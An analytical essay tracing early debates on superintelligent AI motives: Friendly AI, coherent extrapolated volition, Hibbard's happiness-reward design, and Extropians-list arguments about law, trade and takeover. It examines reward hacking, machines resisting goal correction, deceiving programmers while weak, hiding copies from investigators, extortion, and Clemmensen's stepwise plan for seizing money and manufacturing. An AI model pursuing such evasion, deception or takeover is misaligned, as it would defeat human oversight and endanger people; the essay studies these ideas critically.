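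Bostrom's discussion of display reads like an answer to Robbins's peacock, although Bostrom doesn't mention Robbins. Beautiful behaviour that uses a lot of energy survives in nature because it proves that an animal is healthy or strong. But much of it depends on sexual selection, and software doesn't need to attract mates. Minds could also prove their qualities with less effort by letting an auditor inspect them, much as a lender today looks at bank statements and mostly ignores the applicant's watch. Some displays are also simply wasteful, like the Kwakiutl ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroyed their own wealth. So Robbins was right that selection doesn't always favour grim efficiency, but he had no reason to expect it to favour anything people value instead.

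Even if advanced minds checked every copy for errors, competition could still select for certain motives, because some people alive today already have the motives that win. They would happily upload, copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. A stronger objection is that competition selects for patience without changing a mind's final goal. A mind that loves art can put it off, invest like its rivals and enjoy the proceeds later. Bostrom recognized a similar possibility, but worried that such minds would have to suppress their inclinations forever. The objection therefore works only if the competition eventually ends.

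Bostrom argued that law and taxation could make a decent life competitive again, for example by taxing the outsourcing of thought and subsidizing the kinds of minds people value. He didn't trust a free market to do this alone. Powerful growth-seekers might steal from others or capture governments, values might drift over time, and everyone might wait for someone else to pay for preserving the good life. No single country could do it either, since a country that taxed growth would fall behind those that didn't. He concluded that this would require a singleton, which could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a dictatorship or a benevolent superintelligent machine.

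This fits awkwardly with Bostrom's paper of the year before, where he thought the first superintelligence might well have no rivals. Without rivals there would be no selection, and its original goal would determine the outcome. The Darwinian argument requires many minds at roughly the same level. Whether design or competition determines the motives therefore depends largely on whether one project gets far ahead of the rest, which is a question about economics and technology rather than motivation.

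A singleton can hold off the growth-seekers, but it also carries a risk. Bostrom points out in *What is a Singleton?* that a country that ruins its own economy may at least lose ground to its competitors, while "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". Whoever forms a singleton must therefore have decent aims beforehand, because no competitor will be left to correct them.

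## Design proposals for a benevolent machine

If intelligence doesn't bring good will with it, someone has to build good will into the machine. In 1996 nobody on the Extropians list had worked out how to do this. By 2001 Yudkowsky and Hibbard had produced rival designs, and in 2004 Yudkowsky changed his mind about what his machine should aim at. The easiest way to compare the designs is to give each the same simple request to make people happy.

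### Raising a machine like a child

On 26 August 1996 Max More warned the list that powerful machines in the computer networks could commit extortion on a huge scale, so researchers should pay attention to the values they built in. Anders Sandberg agreed the next day but thought values might be hard to write as code. He liked an idea from the science-fiction writer David Brin, whose stories had people raising AIs somewhat like human children so that they acquired human values. Sandberg guessed that an AI living on the internet might join the fight against censorship, since censorship would limit it.

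A machine raised this way would have years of experience of what people mean by happiness, so nobody would need to define the word before asking the machine to make people happy. But upbringing, like moral reasoning, may need feelings to build on. A machine without sympathy or a wish for approval might learn human values as an anthropologist learns the customs of a tribe, without adopting any of them. Sandberg's example suggests this possibility, because his AI opposes censorship for interfering with what it wants to do. His proposal still needed an account of what the machine should start with.

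### Friendliness as the only goal

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, tried to provide a design for a benevolent machine. He ruled out any solution that relied on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and assumed nobody could restrain it by force. It would therefore have to want to be Friendly, and keep wanting this after rewriting its own code.

The design separates supergoals, which the machine pursues for their own sake, from subgoals, which it pursues only because it predicts that they will lead to a supergoal. Friendliness is the only supergoal, so everything else has value only as a means to it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an outcome is worth 14.81 and an event has an 83 per cent chance of leading to it, so the event is worth 12.29. If the machine learns that the event doesn't lead to the outcome, it stops valuing the event.

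Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would want to become more intelligent because it could then do people more good. Programmers might make self-improvement a second supergoal to get the machine to concentrate on it, but Yudkowsky called that an incorrect hack. With that second supergoal, the machine would have a reason to keep improving itself even at people's expense.

The machine would keep Friendliness as its goal because it would judge any change of goal by the goal it already had, which is the reason Bostrom gave two years later. It would even help build safeguards, since radiation might flip a bit in its memory and turn it into something it would regard as unFriendly.

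A machine that keeps its goals also keeps any mistakes its programmers made in them. Suppose it has three supergoals and the programmers want to delete the third. The machine will stop them, because its future self will pursue all three of its present goals if it does and only two if it doesn't.

Yudkowsky's remedy, which he called "external reference semantics", was to have the machine treat its supergoals as hypotheses about something outside itself. What the programmers say then counts as evidence about what Friendliness really is. In his worked example, the machine is 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly. It expects the programmers to condemn an unFriendly action nine times in ten and a Friendly one only once in 10,000. When they condemn this action, the machine updates its estimate. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the programmers complain correctly in 9,000 and mistakenly in 9.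 The machine is now 99.9 per cent sure that the action is unFriendly and drops it, so nobody has to overpower the machine.

The result depends heavily on the machine's trust in its programmers. If it thought they would condemn a Friendly action half the time, the same complaint would raise its estimate that the action is unFriendly only from 10 to about 17 per cent. Yudkowsky admitted it was circular for the machine to base its opinion of the programmers partly on what they told it, but he thought this tolerable because the machine could test their reliability. He also warned that calling a number a probability doesn't make it one. In a careless design, the machine would pursue whatever events raised the number.

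Yudkowsky tried out versions of the design on a request that is vague in the same way as "make people happy". A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. A version with a fixed goal carries on despite his protest, because changing its goal would mean fewer copies. A version that also has the goal of satisfying him offers to rewire his brain so that he will be satisfied. A more sophisticated version accepts that he is correcting an error, but it has already transformed the Midwest. The final version remembers getting goals wrong before, decides that it would lose little by waiting ten seconds, and checks with him first.

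If told to make people happy, an AI like the final version might consider drugging everyone, ask whether that was what was meant, and learn from the horrified answer. But it asks because it is unsure, so it would have much less reason to ask about a mistaken conclusion it felt certain of.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a system called Novamente, doubted that the goal would survive. Goertzel (2002) believed that minds naturally place their most abstract values above more particular ones, as part of a structure he called the "dual network". Yudkowsky had instead put being good to humans, quite a particular value, above more general ones such as creating new ideas. Goertzel expected such a mind to return to the natural order as it repeatedly modified itself. He preferred to start with broad values that a nonhuman mind might find natural, and to instil them through both programming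 and teaching.

Goertzel acknowledged that the dual network was only a hypothesis and that nobody had a framework for working out the odds. He put the chance of drift extremely high and thought that Yudkowsky put it fairly low. He was right that, although an agent that chooses its changes carefully will protect its goal, a complicated system can also change in ways it did not choose. His alternative was to make life in general the machine's basic value. That value is more likely to last but might protect people less, because human life would become a derived value, which Goertzel compared to the value people place on cows. Such a machine would make people happy only to the extent that doing so served its broader values.

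### Rewards for human happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because rules are always ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He proposed that machines learn as animals do, through reward and punishment, based on human happiness. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into a more powerful machine as its basic emotions, so that people's happiness rewarded it and their unhappiness punished it. The machine would also learn to predict happiness, which would give it a reason to care about people's future.

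Hibbard foresaw some of the problems. For a machine that maximizes average happiness, an unhappy person's death counts as an improvement. If nine people score 8 and a tenth scores 2, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 when the tenth person dies. He wanted the machine to value everyone separately, as a mother values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed. He also thought it very dangerous to give the machine any interests of its own. In his view, it shouldn't even want human company, though it could be glad when people wanted its company.

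In May 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a machine could satisfy his definition of happiness without achieving its aim, by giving people a euphoric drug or making quintillions of tiny mannequins. He said the design would seem to work as long as the machine was too weak to replace people. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world that linked happiness to a loving family, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness to loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that he himself responded to the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

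This doesn't fully answer the objection. Hibbard wouldn't accept the tape recording because he cares about his wife. A machine could also recognize that the recording isn't her, but if the recording earned the same reward, the machine would have no reason to reject it. Hibbard made a stronger point in the same message. He noted that Yudkowsky's argument works against any definition tied to something observable, and that a goal tied to nothing observable lets designers read whatever they like into it.

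Yudkowsky and Hibbard had also disagreed about whether a reward-driven machine would remain reward-driven. In December 2002 Yudkowsky argued that a machine able to modify itself would delete its reward system, since that system would only turn it away from its current goals. Hibbard replied that this described a poor learner. A good one has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a later reward, which requires a model of the world. It can then use the model to plan, so its goals grow out of the rewards and don't compete with them. That is a reasonable account of how such a machine would think, but it doesn't solve the problem of the mannequins, because a machine that plans well is also better at finding easy substitutes.

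In a 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer better than any human, which such pictures would not fool. Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Magical Categories* that the machine wouldn't need to be fooled. Suppose the trainers label three human smiles "yes" and a handful of frowns, cats, boats and cars "no". A rule that accepts only human smiles fits these labels, but so does a rule that also accepts molecular smiley faces, because the examples included none. The machine may be able to tell a picture from a person, but its training examples don't establish that the difference matters.

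To illustrate, he told a story that he had never managed to trace and that may not be true. In the story, Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead.

The argument about labels shows that examples alone can't guarantee that a machine learns the intended rule, but it doesn't show that the machine would pick the smiley faces. Learning programs favour some rules over others, and Yudkowsky agreed that the choice depends on how the machine generalizes. His other objection holds even if the machine learns exactly what a human smile is. Once it had the power, he wrote, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. A reader added in a comment that the few smiles such a machine earned by pleasing its programmers would matter little compared with the number it could manufacture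 later, so its main reason to behave well early on would be to deceive them.

By then Hibbard had changed the design to let the recognizer keep learning, in a 2004 paper that he quoted in his protest. One set of processes would learn who is human and who is happy, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognized as human agreed with its judgments. Another set would learn how to act, with happiness as its reward. People could then correct the machine as the world changed. But the people it recognized as human would also help decide whom it recognized as human, so an early mistake could reinforce itself. Yudkowsky similarly worried that the machine would mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

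In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that his design, which was very nearly just "make people happy", had a fatal flaw, though he never accepted the smiley-face argument against it. The machine would earn the most reward by modifying people so that they became easier to satisfy. While it was weak, it would offer people medicine, company and good advice. Once it was strong, it would compare all that with the effort of altering people until they were content with very little. Hibbard considered the smiley-face argument moot after this, but he had accepted its main point, that a machine can raise its score in ways that defeat the purpose of the score.

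### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky's 2001 design gave a machine a way to correct its idea of Friendliness but didn't settle whose idea was right. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) answered with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions but fail to get him the diamond. Yudkowsky's term "volition" includes what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

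The machine would extrapolate each person's volition by modeling their mind and predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. If Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but also wishes he were free of hatred, the murder isn't part of his volition. The machine would also predict how people would influence one another if they had "grown up farther together". It would start from everyone alive at the time, and the programmers would have no bigger vote than anyone else.

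Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to explain why he chose to include everybody. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to get it right, and he asked what advice he could give them. They would never adopt his values, but he could advise them to distrust their present selves and consult all of humanity. They could give him the same advice, so he decided to follow it himself.

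People would still disagree, even after this reflection. The machine was to act only where their extrapolated wishes "cohere", which depends on how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A strong and settled wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a faint and muddled one held by 60 per cent. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. If its predictions of people's wishes varied too widely, it would leave the question alone, call a programmer or shut itself down.

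Yudkowsky hoped for more agreement than politics would suggest. He argued that many quarrels rest on factual mistakes, and that the hatreds of two enemies cancel out while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up. Two days after writing the rules about balance, he decided that they probably belonged in some later society, because in the starting design they would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt. The machine's first job was to find out what humanity wanted to replace that attempt with, whether another AI, a constitution or nothing. In a message to SL4 that June, he stressed that the collective volition would itself determine what went into the machine's code, rather than being an outside master for the machine to please.

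A request to make people happy would get the same treatment as Fred's request for box A. The machine would ask what the speaker and everyone else would want on reflection. If nearly everyone would reject a life of drugged bliss, it would not impose one. It might find broad agreement on curing a painful disease. If people split over whether to numb the grief of the bereaved, it would leave the grief alone. (Yudkowsky discouraged guesses of this kind and set a price for making them on SL4: a donation to his institute of ten dollars for 48 hours.)

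Yudkowsky also considered the possibility that 80 per cent of people would remain selfish however much they reflected. They might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule wouldn't hurt them, or they might vote to leave out the other 20 per cent altogether. He accepted that his design didn't rule this out, but he thought that if the programmers wrote in a bill of rights to prevent it, they would be taking over the world. He allowed them only an off switch, perhaps held by a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. After a rejection the programmers could try another definition, but he thought that making more than about three attempts would be incompetent.

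The Last Judge would find it hard to decide what to veto. Yudkowsky pointed out that much of American life in 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800, including many who opposed slavery. The judge would block moral progress if he vetoed everything that shocked him, but learning to ignore his shock might lead him to approve the cruelty he was there to stop.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) doubted that people's wishes would converge. (SIAI was Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.) Yudkowsky had planned for his machine to fail safely in that case, but Hibbard noted that this would not stop other people from building a superintelligence by other means. Hibbard also asked what values would guide the machine before it was intelligent enough to extrapolate those wishes. Yudkowsky had left that question to a technical theory he hadn't finished.

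Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky mocked him for relying on machines to read emotions and then described a machine that would change the rules if people screamed. The complaint is fair, because someone has to teach the machine what "person" and "knew more" mean, and examples can mislead it about those as easily as about "smile". His objection that the proposal assumed a final state of human history was less fair, because Yudkowsky had presented it as a temporary starting point.

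Hibbard concluded that Yudkowsky's proposal was much like his own, since any intelligent machine predicts the future. But Hibbard's machine pursues only happiness, while Yudkowsky's would also protect liberty or anything else that people turned out to care about. Goertzel wrote his essay before Yudkowsky's proposal, but his objection applies to it in a weaker form. Giving people what they would want on reflection is a more abstract goal than Friendliness, so it fits better at the top of his hierarchy, but it is still about humans.

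### Human feedback and written principles

AI companies in 2025 and 2026 commonly trained their language models on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and training then rewards the model for answers that this program scores highly. This is much like Hibbard's plan, in which engineers first build a recognizer of human approval and then use it as the reward. However, the people giving feedback judge individual answers, not how happy anyone's life turns out. Training can therefore reward flattering answers instead of useful ones, which is a mild case of the problem Yudkowsky described.

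Companies also trained models to follow written principles, for instance by having a model check answers against a text. In 2004 Yudkowsky had ridiculed plans to give a machine a list of commandments, because he thought moral statements make sense only to a mind that is already human. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before it is trained on any principles, so it has much of the background he expected to be missing, and something like the upbringing Sandberg wanted. When asked to make people happy, it can usually tell that nobody means drugs or surgery. This shows that it understands the request, but Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed about whether a machine would still act on its understanding once it had the power to do otherwise. The training also involves nothing like an extrapolation of humanity's wishes, since it uses principles from the company and preferences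 from the people the company asks.

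## Arguments from trade and law, and scenarios of takeover

A machine without good will might still treat people decently if robbing them would leave it worse off than dealing with them. Subscribers to the Extropians list argued about this between 26 August and 4 September 1996, in a thread called "Thinking about the future". Some thought the law would restrain a superintelligence, and others thought trade would. Dan Clemmensen disagreed with both groups and described how a machine could within weeks become too powerful for law or trade to restrain.

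### Police, property and extortion

On 26 August Anders Sandberg doubted that machines would crowd people out, because the two would want to live in different places. Earth's corrosive air and deep gravity well would make it a miserable place for a machine built by nanotechnology, and raw materials would be easier to gather in the asteroid belt. He imagined the machines settling there and trading their products for "interesting biological experiences" from Earth. Alternatively, he suggested, people might become parts of larger organisms and supply optimism, irrational behaviour and the ability to scratch well.

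More replied a few hours later that people and machines might first have to share the same space for a while. He thought superintelligent software would probably arrive before really good robots, but could still spread through the computer networks that people already relied on for crucial work. People would be in a strong position as long as the software needed them for physical tasks. He warned about its values because it could still extort a great deal from them.

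Extortion works only if the victim believes the threat. More's machine would run on the networks it threatened, so it could not credibly threaten to crash them all, but it could more believably threaten one bank or power company at a time. Sandberg remarked the next day that any superintelligence could work out that humans react irrationally to extortion, and this irrationality can protect people. If a bank would lose $100 million by refusing and $10 million by paying, a cool-headed manager would pay. But if the machine expects an angry manager to refuse and call the police, it has little reason to make the threat. Some people do pay ransoms, though, so a patient machine could look for the cool-headed managers.

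Hanson thought More overestimated how much values keep the peace. He wrote that the United States' usual peace with Mexico has little to do with how much Americans value Mexican lives, and that affection isn't why tall people spare short people. He pointed instead to armies that deter other states, laws that deter criminals, and people's need for one another. He concluded that there was little to fear from AIs "who are not enslaved" and who take part in the same institutions as everyone else, owning property and allying themselves with different nations and corporations. He added that people did have something to fear from a machine that could do their job better for less money.

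Hanson didn't explain his conditions, but they make sense. A machine with money may have more to lose by rebelling than an enslaved one. Machines with allies in different countries are also less likely to all end up on the same side. These conditions favor peace, but they don't prevent an economic takeover. A machine that can own property could acquire most of the world's capital without breaking a law, and the police would protect its property.

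Bostrom asked whether Hanson meant that human values hardly vary, or that society mostly determines them. Hanson said no, he meant that legal and military deterrence prevents violence among agents with a wide variety of values. On 30 August Bostrom restated this view more bluntly, saying that a somewhat malicious machine would leave people alone because harming them was illegal and the police would come for it. Hanson confirmed that this was the idea. He said that in the worst case people would hunt the machine down and kill it, and if that was not enough of a deterrent, they might kill all its kin.

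A machine should expect to lose by committing a crime if the chance that people catch and punish it, multiplied by what it would then lose, is greater than what it would gain. Hanson had a good reason to expect this to hold for machines with many different values, because a destroyed machine can't pursue any goal, so nearly every machine has a lot to lose. Even the threat against kin applies to software. A machine that wants paperclips for their own sake loses little by being destroyed if its copies carry on, but it loses everything if people destroy the copies too.

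The weak point is p. Suppose the machine has hidden copies of itself on 1,000 computers, and investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy. If those chances are independent, the investigators will find them all only about once in 23,000 attempts. A more intelligent machine lowers p further, because it can hide better and choose crimes that nobody recognizes as crimes.

Law also takes time to work. In a message archived under 1999, Yudkowsky argued that a free society with nanotechnology would not last long enough for legal issues to matter, because any research lab could make either a weapon that destroys everything or a computer far beyond human ability. This objection depends on every lab having nanotechnology. If building a superintelligence takes a large organization several years, courts and governments have time to act, although they may not.

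### A persuader and its rivals

On 3 September Bostrom distinguished moderately clever machines from one a million times faster than a human brain. If a moderately clever machine misbehaved in a laboratory, someone would switch it off. If it ran a banking system, the losses could be great, but it could hardly destroy everything unless people also gave it control of something like the American nuclear arsenal. The much faster machine could do its damage by giving reasonable-sounding advice, so it might never commit an act that would prompt Hanson's police to intervene.

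Bostrom argued that advice might be enough because small disturbances in a society often have large consequences, and some of these follow regular patterns that a machine might see where people see only coincidence. The machine's power would therefore depend on how much sociology and psychology was left to discover, and on how close the world already was to a disaster, such as a deadly virus from a medical experiment or a minor incident that set China and the United States against each other.

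Bostrom's two reasons are in tension, because if small disturbances have large effects, they also ruin forecasts. Suppose the error in a political forecast doubles every month. A machine that knows the present a thousand times more accurately than people do can then forecast only ten months further ahead, since ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A million times the accuracy would give it twenty months. This limit hardly matters for sabotage, where any disaster will do, but owning the economy requires a particular outcome. A machine could still reach that outcome by adjusting its actions as events unfolded. Bostrom's case is therefore stronger for destruction than for control, which would require a machine that can keep talking to the right people for years.

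Hanson conceded within hours the main point, that people would be at the mercy of a single malicious superintelligence if the rest of the world was far behind, just as they would be with one person who had any vastly superior technology. But he thought that, realistically, no AI would be very far ahead of the others, "so they can police each other". Clemmensen thought Bostrom had been too cautious, and that a machine that could improve itself and wanted to destroy humanity would need weeks rather than decades.

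Bostrom answered Hanson on 4 September. One machine might break away by finding a radical improvement to its own design, and with access to a nanotechnology laboratory it could win before anyone knew there was a contest. If progress was slower, other machines would exist, but he still doubted that they would protect people. The later machines would in effect be the first one's offspring and might inherit its values. Whoever built the first machine would also be powerful, and success would make them more so, so their values might well go into later machines too. Finally, highly intelligent minds might all come to the same moral conclusion, and it might be that humans should go. (In that case, he wondered in brackets, perhaps people should let it happen.)

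Machines with the same kind of goal can still have conflicting interests. If two machines each want to be the richest agent in the world, each has an excellent reason to report the other to the police. There is no such conflict between two machines that want as many paperclips as possible and don't care who makes them. Hanson's policing therefore works best among selfish machines, or when a machine is bad because of an accident that its rivals didn't share, and worst when many machines descend from the same code and want the same thing for the world at large.

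Machines that monitor each other closely have no particular reason to protect people. A machine will object if a rival seizes a mine it wanted, but the two could agree to take half each. People can rely on these machines for protection only if people are useful allies to at least one of them, or if the machines need a general rule against theft and can't easily make an exception for stealing from humans.

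Hanson's reply also assumes that rivals exist when the first machine needs policing. A few days later, on the same list, Sandberg complained that people kept imagining a workstation at MIT that becomes superintelligent overnight and takes over the world. He expected machines below the human level to come first, then machines at that level, so a superintelligence would have to deal with many human-level minds and large numbers of dog-level ones. Clemmensen replied that his own scenario was more likely, because he expected the first superintelligence to be an experimenter working with a computer and supplying whatever the software lacked. In 1998 Clemmensen wrote that such a pair could improve itself so quickly that there was no reason to expect a second superintelligence before the first had taken over the world. Historical evidence can partly answer whether leading projects stay close together.

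### Knowledge held in human heads

On the evening of 3 September Eric Watt Forste, who doubted that a superintelligence would have a motive to destroy civilization, also argued that it would have a motive to trade. He took the argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that markets make use of scattered knowledge that no central planner could collect. Forste recommended *The Constitution of Liberty* and *Law, Legislation, and Liberty*, which he read as books about computation as well as politics. Anyone seriously worried about an indifferent superintelligence, he thought, should look for the flaws in Hayek's arguments before building one. His own version has these steps:

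1. A superintelligence can only compute. To do anything else, it needs senses and limbs.
2. Building them would take time and resources, and five billion people already have them.
3. People also know a vast number of local facts about resources that the machine could use.
4. The only ways to get all of this knowledge out in a useful form are market prices and, possibly, raising everyone to a higher level of intelligence.
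5. So the machine will reach its goals sooner by cooperating with people than by replacing them.

Forste preferred that the machine raise only people who consented, starting with the transhumanists, and deal with everyone else through the market.

His third step concerns the information carried by prices. Suppose a haulier knows that her truck comes home half empty every Thursday. This fact is in no database and can't be worked out from physics. She makes it useful to others by offering a low price for Thursday loads, which a customer can accept without knowing the reason for it. A machine used to move goods will do better to look at her price than to try to calculate it.

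Clemmensen had already answered much of this. On 29 August a subscriber had asked what an AI would need, since it has no use for food, clothing or shelter, and what people could produce for it. Clemmensen replied that people could help it get more intelligence by building and connecting computers. The machine would "use" people as they use each other, by hiring them over the telephone or by letter. After a few days or weeks it would have its own automated tools, and people's usefulness would no longer be a reason to preserve humanity. On 4 September Clemmensen added that working through people involves contracts and management, and that a superintelligence should be able to build something more efficient.

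People would certainly be slow to work with. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, a ten-minute telephone call would seem to last about nineteen years. The machine would have a strong reason to replace human workers if it could, but it would first have to depend on them through a great many such slow exchanges.

The haulier's knowledge also loses its value along with her truck. She knows about Thursday loads, a loose gearbox and a customer who pays late, but this matters only to someone who uses the present system of trucks and customers. A machine that builds its own transport from raw materials needs to know where the ore is and what the ground is like, which it can learn with instruments. Much of the knowledge that Forste counted on is about getting things done with people and their tools, so it gives the machine less reason to trade once the machine no longer depends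 on them.

Another part of the knowledge is about what people want, which nobody could learn from instruments alone. A machine needs this knowledge only if it wants to sell to people or cares about them. Hayek's argument therefore gives a benevolent machine an excellent reason to leave people free to choose, since the machine could easily be wrong about what is good for them, but it gives an indifferent machine much less reason to do so.

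Forste's argument also doesn't address economic takeover, because a machine can use prices and still end up owning nearly everything that has a price. He wasn't greatly worried about dominant firms. When Goertzel complained on the list in July 1996 that free markets drift towards monopoly, citing Microsoft, Forste replied that Microsoft's dominance didn't hurt him because it forced competitors to make better products to keep a share of the market. This is a fair defence as long as some competitor can make a better product, which would not be the case if the dominant firm were better at making everything.

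### The gains from trade and the gains from theft

Economists use comparative advantage to explain why a party that is better at everything still trades with weaker ones. The party with a comparative advantage in a product is the one that gives up the least of other things to make it. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make either 1,000 units of research or 1,000 units of food, while a person can make either 1 unit of research or 10 of food. (Food stands for anything the machine might want from people.) The machine is a thousand times better at research and a hundred times better at food. But it gives up a whole unit of research for each unit of food it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a unit.

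Suppose each unit of food trades for half a unit of research. The person spends her hour making 10 units of food and trades them for 5 units of research, four more than she could have produced herself. The machine gives up 5 units of research for the food instead of the 10 it would have given up to make the food itself, so it saves 5. Both are better off, even though the machine is vastly more productive.

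The calculation leaves out theft. The machine could seize the land the person lives on and the energy they use. If that land and energy could run a hundredth of a machine, seizing them would give the machine 10 units an hour, twice what it gains from trade.

| What the machine does | Its gain per hour, in units of research |
|---|---|
| Buys 10 units of food at half a unit each | 5 |
| Buys them at a tenth of a unit each, the least the person would accept | 9 |
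| Seizes land and energy that could run a thousandth of a machine | 1 |
| Seizes land and energy that could run a hundredth of a machine | 10 |

In the last row, the person can't save herself by lowering her price, because trade is worth only 9 units to the machine even if she gives up her whole gain. Better technology makes her position worse. If a later machine does the same work with a tenth of the land and energy, her share of them will run a tenth of a machine and produce 100 units an hour. Trade with her will still be worth at most 9, because she makes only 10 units of food. Comparative advantage shows that the machine gains by trading with her instead of ignoring her, but not that it gains by letting her live on land it could use.

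Hanson's police might deter the machine from robbing one person but fail to deter it from robbing a city. At the middle price, robbing one person earns the machine 5 units an hour more than trading with them, or 43,800 a year. A one per cent annual chance of losing a year's output of 8.76 million units is an expected loss of 87,600, which is enough to deter the theft. But robbing three people gains it 131,400, so the same threat no longer works unless robbing more people also makes the machine likelier to get caught.

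Secure property would help people more than trade in food. If the machine has to respect the person's title to land on which it could earn 10 units an hour, it should be willing to pay her nearly that much in rent, and she could live better by renting out the land than by growing food to sell to the machine. People who own no land could sell only their labour, and their wages might fall a long way.

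The list had its own version of the trade argument. On 22 September 1996 Clemmensen claimed that nanotechnology would make it cheaper to produce almost anything at home than to ship it from a central site. Hanson said this was not self-evident and asked him to defend it. Clemmensen admitted that it might not be, but held that assemblers could make most things from only matter and energy, retooling themselves as they went. A week later Lyle Burkhead argued, in what he called the Gradient Theorem, that as long as such "genie machines" use energy and take time to work, self-sufficiency is unstable and their owners will be drawn towards more trade.

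Clemmensen objected that this works only if transport costs less than the difference between the buyer's and the seller's costs of making the article. Burkhead accepted the condition and replied that genie machines could also build trucks. In the food example, buyer and seller together gain 9 units an hour, so trade stops once delivery costs more than that. Clemmensen was right that this is a question about costs, but neither he nor Burkhead had figures for a technology that didn't exist. Their argument also concerned people who each owned a genie machine, so it has little bearing on people who own nothing comparable.

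### Clemmensen's few weeks

Clemmensen had sketched a takeover in his paper of April 1996. In it, a program first rewrites itself until it makes the best possible use of every computer on the internet, which takes a few hours at most. It then looks for companies with the right equipment, companies hungry enough to start on an order at once, and companies ripe for a takeover. A human-level mind would need between a few days and three weeks to gain control of the machinery, Clemmensen estimated, but the program might do it in hours. His message of 4 September told the story in the first person, as if he were part of the machine:

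1. A person and a computer working together become the first superintelligence, and it adds to its own computing power.
2. It takes control of the financial system, or at least of a serious amount of money.
3. It solves the remaining engineering problems of nanotechnology.
4. It sends purchase orders to makers of machine tools, hires people and builds the first assemblers.
5. The assemblers copy themselves and build whatever senses, limbs and computers it wants.
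6. Within weeks it has more intelligence and more means of acting than all of humanity combined.

The first step has a problem that Clemmensen didn't discuss. He expected a superintelligence soon because a person could supply the goals, the pattern recognition and the decisions that software couldn't manage, so nobody would need a breakthrough in AI. But a faster computer doesn't make the person any faster. If she does a tenth of the work and the computer's share comes to take no time at all, the pair works only ten times as fast as before. To go beyond that, the computer has to take over her part, which requires the very breakthrough the partnership was supposed to avoid. His reason for expecting the machine early therefore conflicts with his reason for expecting it to grow fast. (He did say in 1998 that the machine might choose to decouple from its human. He didn't say how it would manage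 without her.)

The second step is easier to believe in its modest form. On 30 August Clemmensen had suggested that a machine on the internet could easily get valid credit card numbers and bank accounts. It might also earn money honestly by selling software or advice. Seizing the entire financial system would be a mistake. Suppliers accept money because they expect others to accept it from them, and they would stop if they learned that one thief controlled it all. Buying companies would be slower than he allowed. Securities rules in the United States require a public tender offer for a company's shares to stay open for at least twenty business days, which alone is longer than his three weeks. A private purchase could be quicker if the owner were willing.

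In the third step, the machine designs assemblers mostly by thinking. Clemmensen believed it could derive most of the knowledge it lacked from first principles. That is reasonable where the laws are known and the calculations are manageable, but engineers also run tests because materials have impurities and designs have unforeseen faults. Thinking a million times faster doesn't speed up a chemical reaction. This step also requires assemblers to be possible, which chemists disputed.

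Ordering parts and hiring people, by contrast, require no new science. Companies take orders from customers they have never met, and people accept work by letter and telephone. More had thought that people would keep a strong position while the machine needed them for physical work, but they would hold that position only as a group, and the machine would deal with them one at a time. If a toolmaker turned down a suspicious order, he would lose a sale and the machine would call another toolmaker. None of them would need to know what the parts were for. The orders would still take time to fill, since a workshop can't deliver a precision machine the same day.

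The timing of the fifth step depends almost entirely on how quickly the equipment can copy itself. Growing from one gram of machinery to a million tonnes takes 40 doublings. At one doubling a day, that is 40 days, which is close to Clemmensen's "weeks". If ordinary factories and robots do the copying and each doubling takes three months, the same growth takes ten years. He mentioned general-purpose robots as an alternative to nanotechnology, but his timetable would be too short for them.

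None of these steps is absurd, but a slow takeover looks much more plausible than a fast one. A machine that earned money, hired people and built robots over ten years would need no exotic physics. But ten years would give rivals time to catch up and governments time to notice, so Hanson's restraints might work. Clemmensen's machine escapes those restraints only because it is fast, and its speed is the part of his scenario he had the least support for.

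He was also unsure what would happen to people. He wrote that a machine with his own morality would try to preserve the humanity of those who wanted to keep it, but admitted that he couldn't justify this on grounds of usefulness. He hoped that the machine would discover a compelling reason to be nice. In April he had been more fatalistic, calling it futile to try to build a good superintelligence deliberately. By September he was trying to work out how transhumanists could help give it a morality.

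The April paper also argues for hurrying. It says that delay is probably futile if the machine turns out bad, and that if it turns out good, delay denies its benefits to everyone who dies in the meantime. The first claim is wrong even on his own terms, because if the machine is going to kill everybody, a ten-year delay gives them up to ten more years of life. Once he began to hope that people could influence the machine's morality, delay had another possible use, giving them time to work on it.

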